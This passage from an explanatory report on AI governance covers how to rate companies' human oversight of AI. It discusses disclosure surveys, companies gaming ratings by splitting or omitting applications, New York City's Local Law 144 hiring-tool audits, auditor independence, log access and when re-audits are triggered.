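| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |

The other 87.6% of companies either said they had no oversight policy or didn't specify, and the initiative recorded unclear answers as "insufficient information", so some of them may have one. In the British government research mentioned earlier, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs. The two surveys covered different organisations and used different questions, but the contrast suggests how much the result depends on whether researchers read a company's documents or ask its managers, neither of which tests a reviewer.

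Companies that report assessing the impact of their AI are more likely to disclose an oversight policy. Of the 836 that reported any impact assessment, 28.7% also disclosed an oversight policy, compared with about 6% of the remaining companies, a figure calculated from the published percentages. Assessing harm may lead companies to arrange oversight, or some companies may publish more about everything. Size probably matters too, because a large company can afford more governance staff and longer reports. For instance, 16.4% of companies worth $50 billion or more disclosed independent AI ethics resources, compared with 6% of the smallest.

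The invented employer could join the 12.4% by publishing its one-sentence policy, "All outputs are reviewed by a human," even though its reviewers corrected only 52% of planted errors. A company that tested its reviewers every month but published nothing would get "insufficient information". The index is useful for deciding which companies to question, but not for judging which ones oversee AI well. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO similarly tell investors to look for evidence that governance works under real conditions. Nobody seems to have published a company-level rating based on tests of reviewers.

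### How companies can improve a rating without improving oversight

A company can game each way of combining scores. If the invented retailer split its chatbot into three, for sales, deliveries and returns, and each scored 85, the simple mean would rise from 67 to 74. The retailer could raise the weighted mean by adding another harmless application with millions of users. Using the lowest score as the company rating gives the retailer the strongest reason to hide an application, because leaving the hiring tool off the inventory would raise the rating from 45 to 70.

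The rating body can make splitting harder by treating systems with the same purpose and the same reviewers as one application. It can't correct an omission it doesn't know about, so a rating based on the lowest score needs an especially careful check of the inventory. A company might also move its best reviewers to the hiring tool during the test. The assessor can detect this by comparing the names in the test with those in the previous year's logs.

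### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's experience with hiring tools shows what can happen when companies decide for themselves whether an audit requirement applies to them. Under Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated employment decision tool must have an independent auditor check it for race and gender bias every year. The employer must publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer does at least one of the following:

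- relies solely on the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output;
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's decision.

Two employers that use the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. If the invented employer recruited in New York, it could claim that its reviewers gave the application at least as much weight as the tool's proposal. An outsider would struggle to dispute this without the logs, which show that reviewers spent an average of 36 seconds on each application.

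For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the required documents as if they were applying for jobs. Among 391 employers, the students found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such a tool, may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, or may have sent notices by email. Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" to describe this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law.

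Employers also had a financial reason not to publish their audits. The researchers put the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, but a published audit could expose an employer to a discrimination lawsuit that cost much more. This may help explain why nearly all the published results looked good. In most of them, each group's selection rate was more than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, the threshold American regulators use as a rule of thumb to spot possible discrimination. The study can't show how many employers had worse results and kept them private.

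Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits published by early November 2024. These audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city kept no central collection, and some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which made it harder to compare years.

Missing data could also change the results. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's rate is exactly four-fifths of the men's. If another 20 women applied without stating their sex and none advanced, the women's true rate would be two-thirds of the men's.

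New York State's comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

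Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (November 2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, a bigger budget and more staff, and that its early focus includes algorithmic decision-making. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. But stricter enforcement won't by itself remove the incentive to claim that people make the decisions. Inspectors will still have to find out how much weight recruiters give a score, which requires the same evidence as an audit of human oversight.

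A rating body can avoid some of these problems. It can require companies to list every tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight recruiters say they give it, and to sign a statement if they have none. It should keep every published result, including poor ones. It also needs its own test of human reviewers, because audits under Local Law 144 measure how a tool treats different groups, not whether reviewers catch its mistakes.

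### Who pays the auditor

Under Local Law 144, employers hire their own auditors, who must have no financial stake in the company or the outcome. An auditor who wants to be hired again may still hesitate to report bad news. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) warns that contracted auditors risk "audit washing" by catering to their clients. It reserves the term "third-party audit" for audits by people who have no contract with the developer. Others use the term more loosely, so readers of a rating should ask who chose and paid the auditor.

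*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* lists safeguards for audits paid for by the audited company, such as banning auditors from selling the client other services, making them legally liable for false assurance, and having the government select them. A rating body could adapt government selection by collecting a fixed fee from each company and assigning the auditor itself. The auditor would then have less reason to please the company, although the rating body would still depend on companies' fees. Investors could pay instead, but they can't give an auditor access to a company's logs.

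Many AI systems will have no outside auditor. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) explains that under the EU's AI Act, providers check most high-risk systems themselves before putting them on the market. It calls for mandatory independent audits. Two of the paper's nine authors work for a testing company that might benefit from such a rule, but the concern about self-assessment is reasonable.

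### Access to logs and staff

An independent auditor still needs evidence. Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the vendor's model and training data, which makes it hard to audit a tool for bias. This is less of a problem for an audit of human oversight, because the deployer has the logs and the review screens and employs the reviewers. The audit contract should let the auditor:

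- extract the log of each case instead of accepting summaries;
- choose the cases and the people to interview;
- run planted-error tests;
- publish the result, and say so if the company refused access.

The last right is important because confidentiality agreements often keep audit results from the public.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides separate interview questions for leaders, developers, users and others involved with a system. These would help an auditor notice when a manager says that reviewers have plenty of time but the reviewers describe a target of 100 cases an hour. The researchers tried their method on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and discussed it with six experts. They found early evidence that it identifies problems specific to a system, but haven't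 shown that companies improve afterwards.

### How long a rating stays valid

Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using a covered tool if its last bias audit is more than a year old. A year is also a sensible maximum age for the oversight score of a high-harm application, while the score of a low-harm one could remain valid for two or three years. These periods are judgements. A fixed expiry date isn't enough, because a company can change its oversight the day after an audit. Berendt and colleagues recommend periodic re-audits partly because updates and new operating conditions can change how a system works.

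The rating should therefore also name the changes that trigger a new audit. At the invented employer, each of these would be large enough:

| Change | Effect | What the auditor should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A model update cuts the tool's error rate from 5% to 2% | At their tested rates, the reviewers would go from removing 70 errors a year to adding 92 | The planted-error test |
| Applications rise from 10,000 to 13,000 a year, with the same 100 hours of review | Time per application falls from 36 to about 28 seconds | The workload check and the planted-error test |
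| One of the two reviewers leaves, and review time falls to 50 hours | Time per application falls to 18 seconds | The workload check, and a test of the remaining reviewer |

Other triggers could include a new use for the tool, a redesigned review screen or a sudden rise in successful appeals. The auditor needs to re-audit only the affected application. Until that is done, the rating body should mark the application's score as provisional, and the company's grade too if it depends on that score.

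Gradual changes are easy to miss. If applications grew by 2% a month, no single month would look unusual, but the workload would be 27% higher after a year. The company should therefore compare its volume and review hours with those at the last audit, and report both to the rating body every few months.

A deployer may not know that the vendor has updated the model. The contract should require the vendor to give notice, and the deployer can also run the same 100 old applications through a test copy of the tool every month. If the results change noticeably, the reviewers need a new test.
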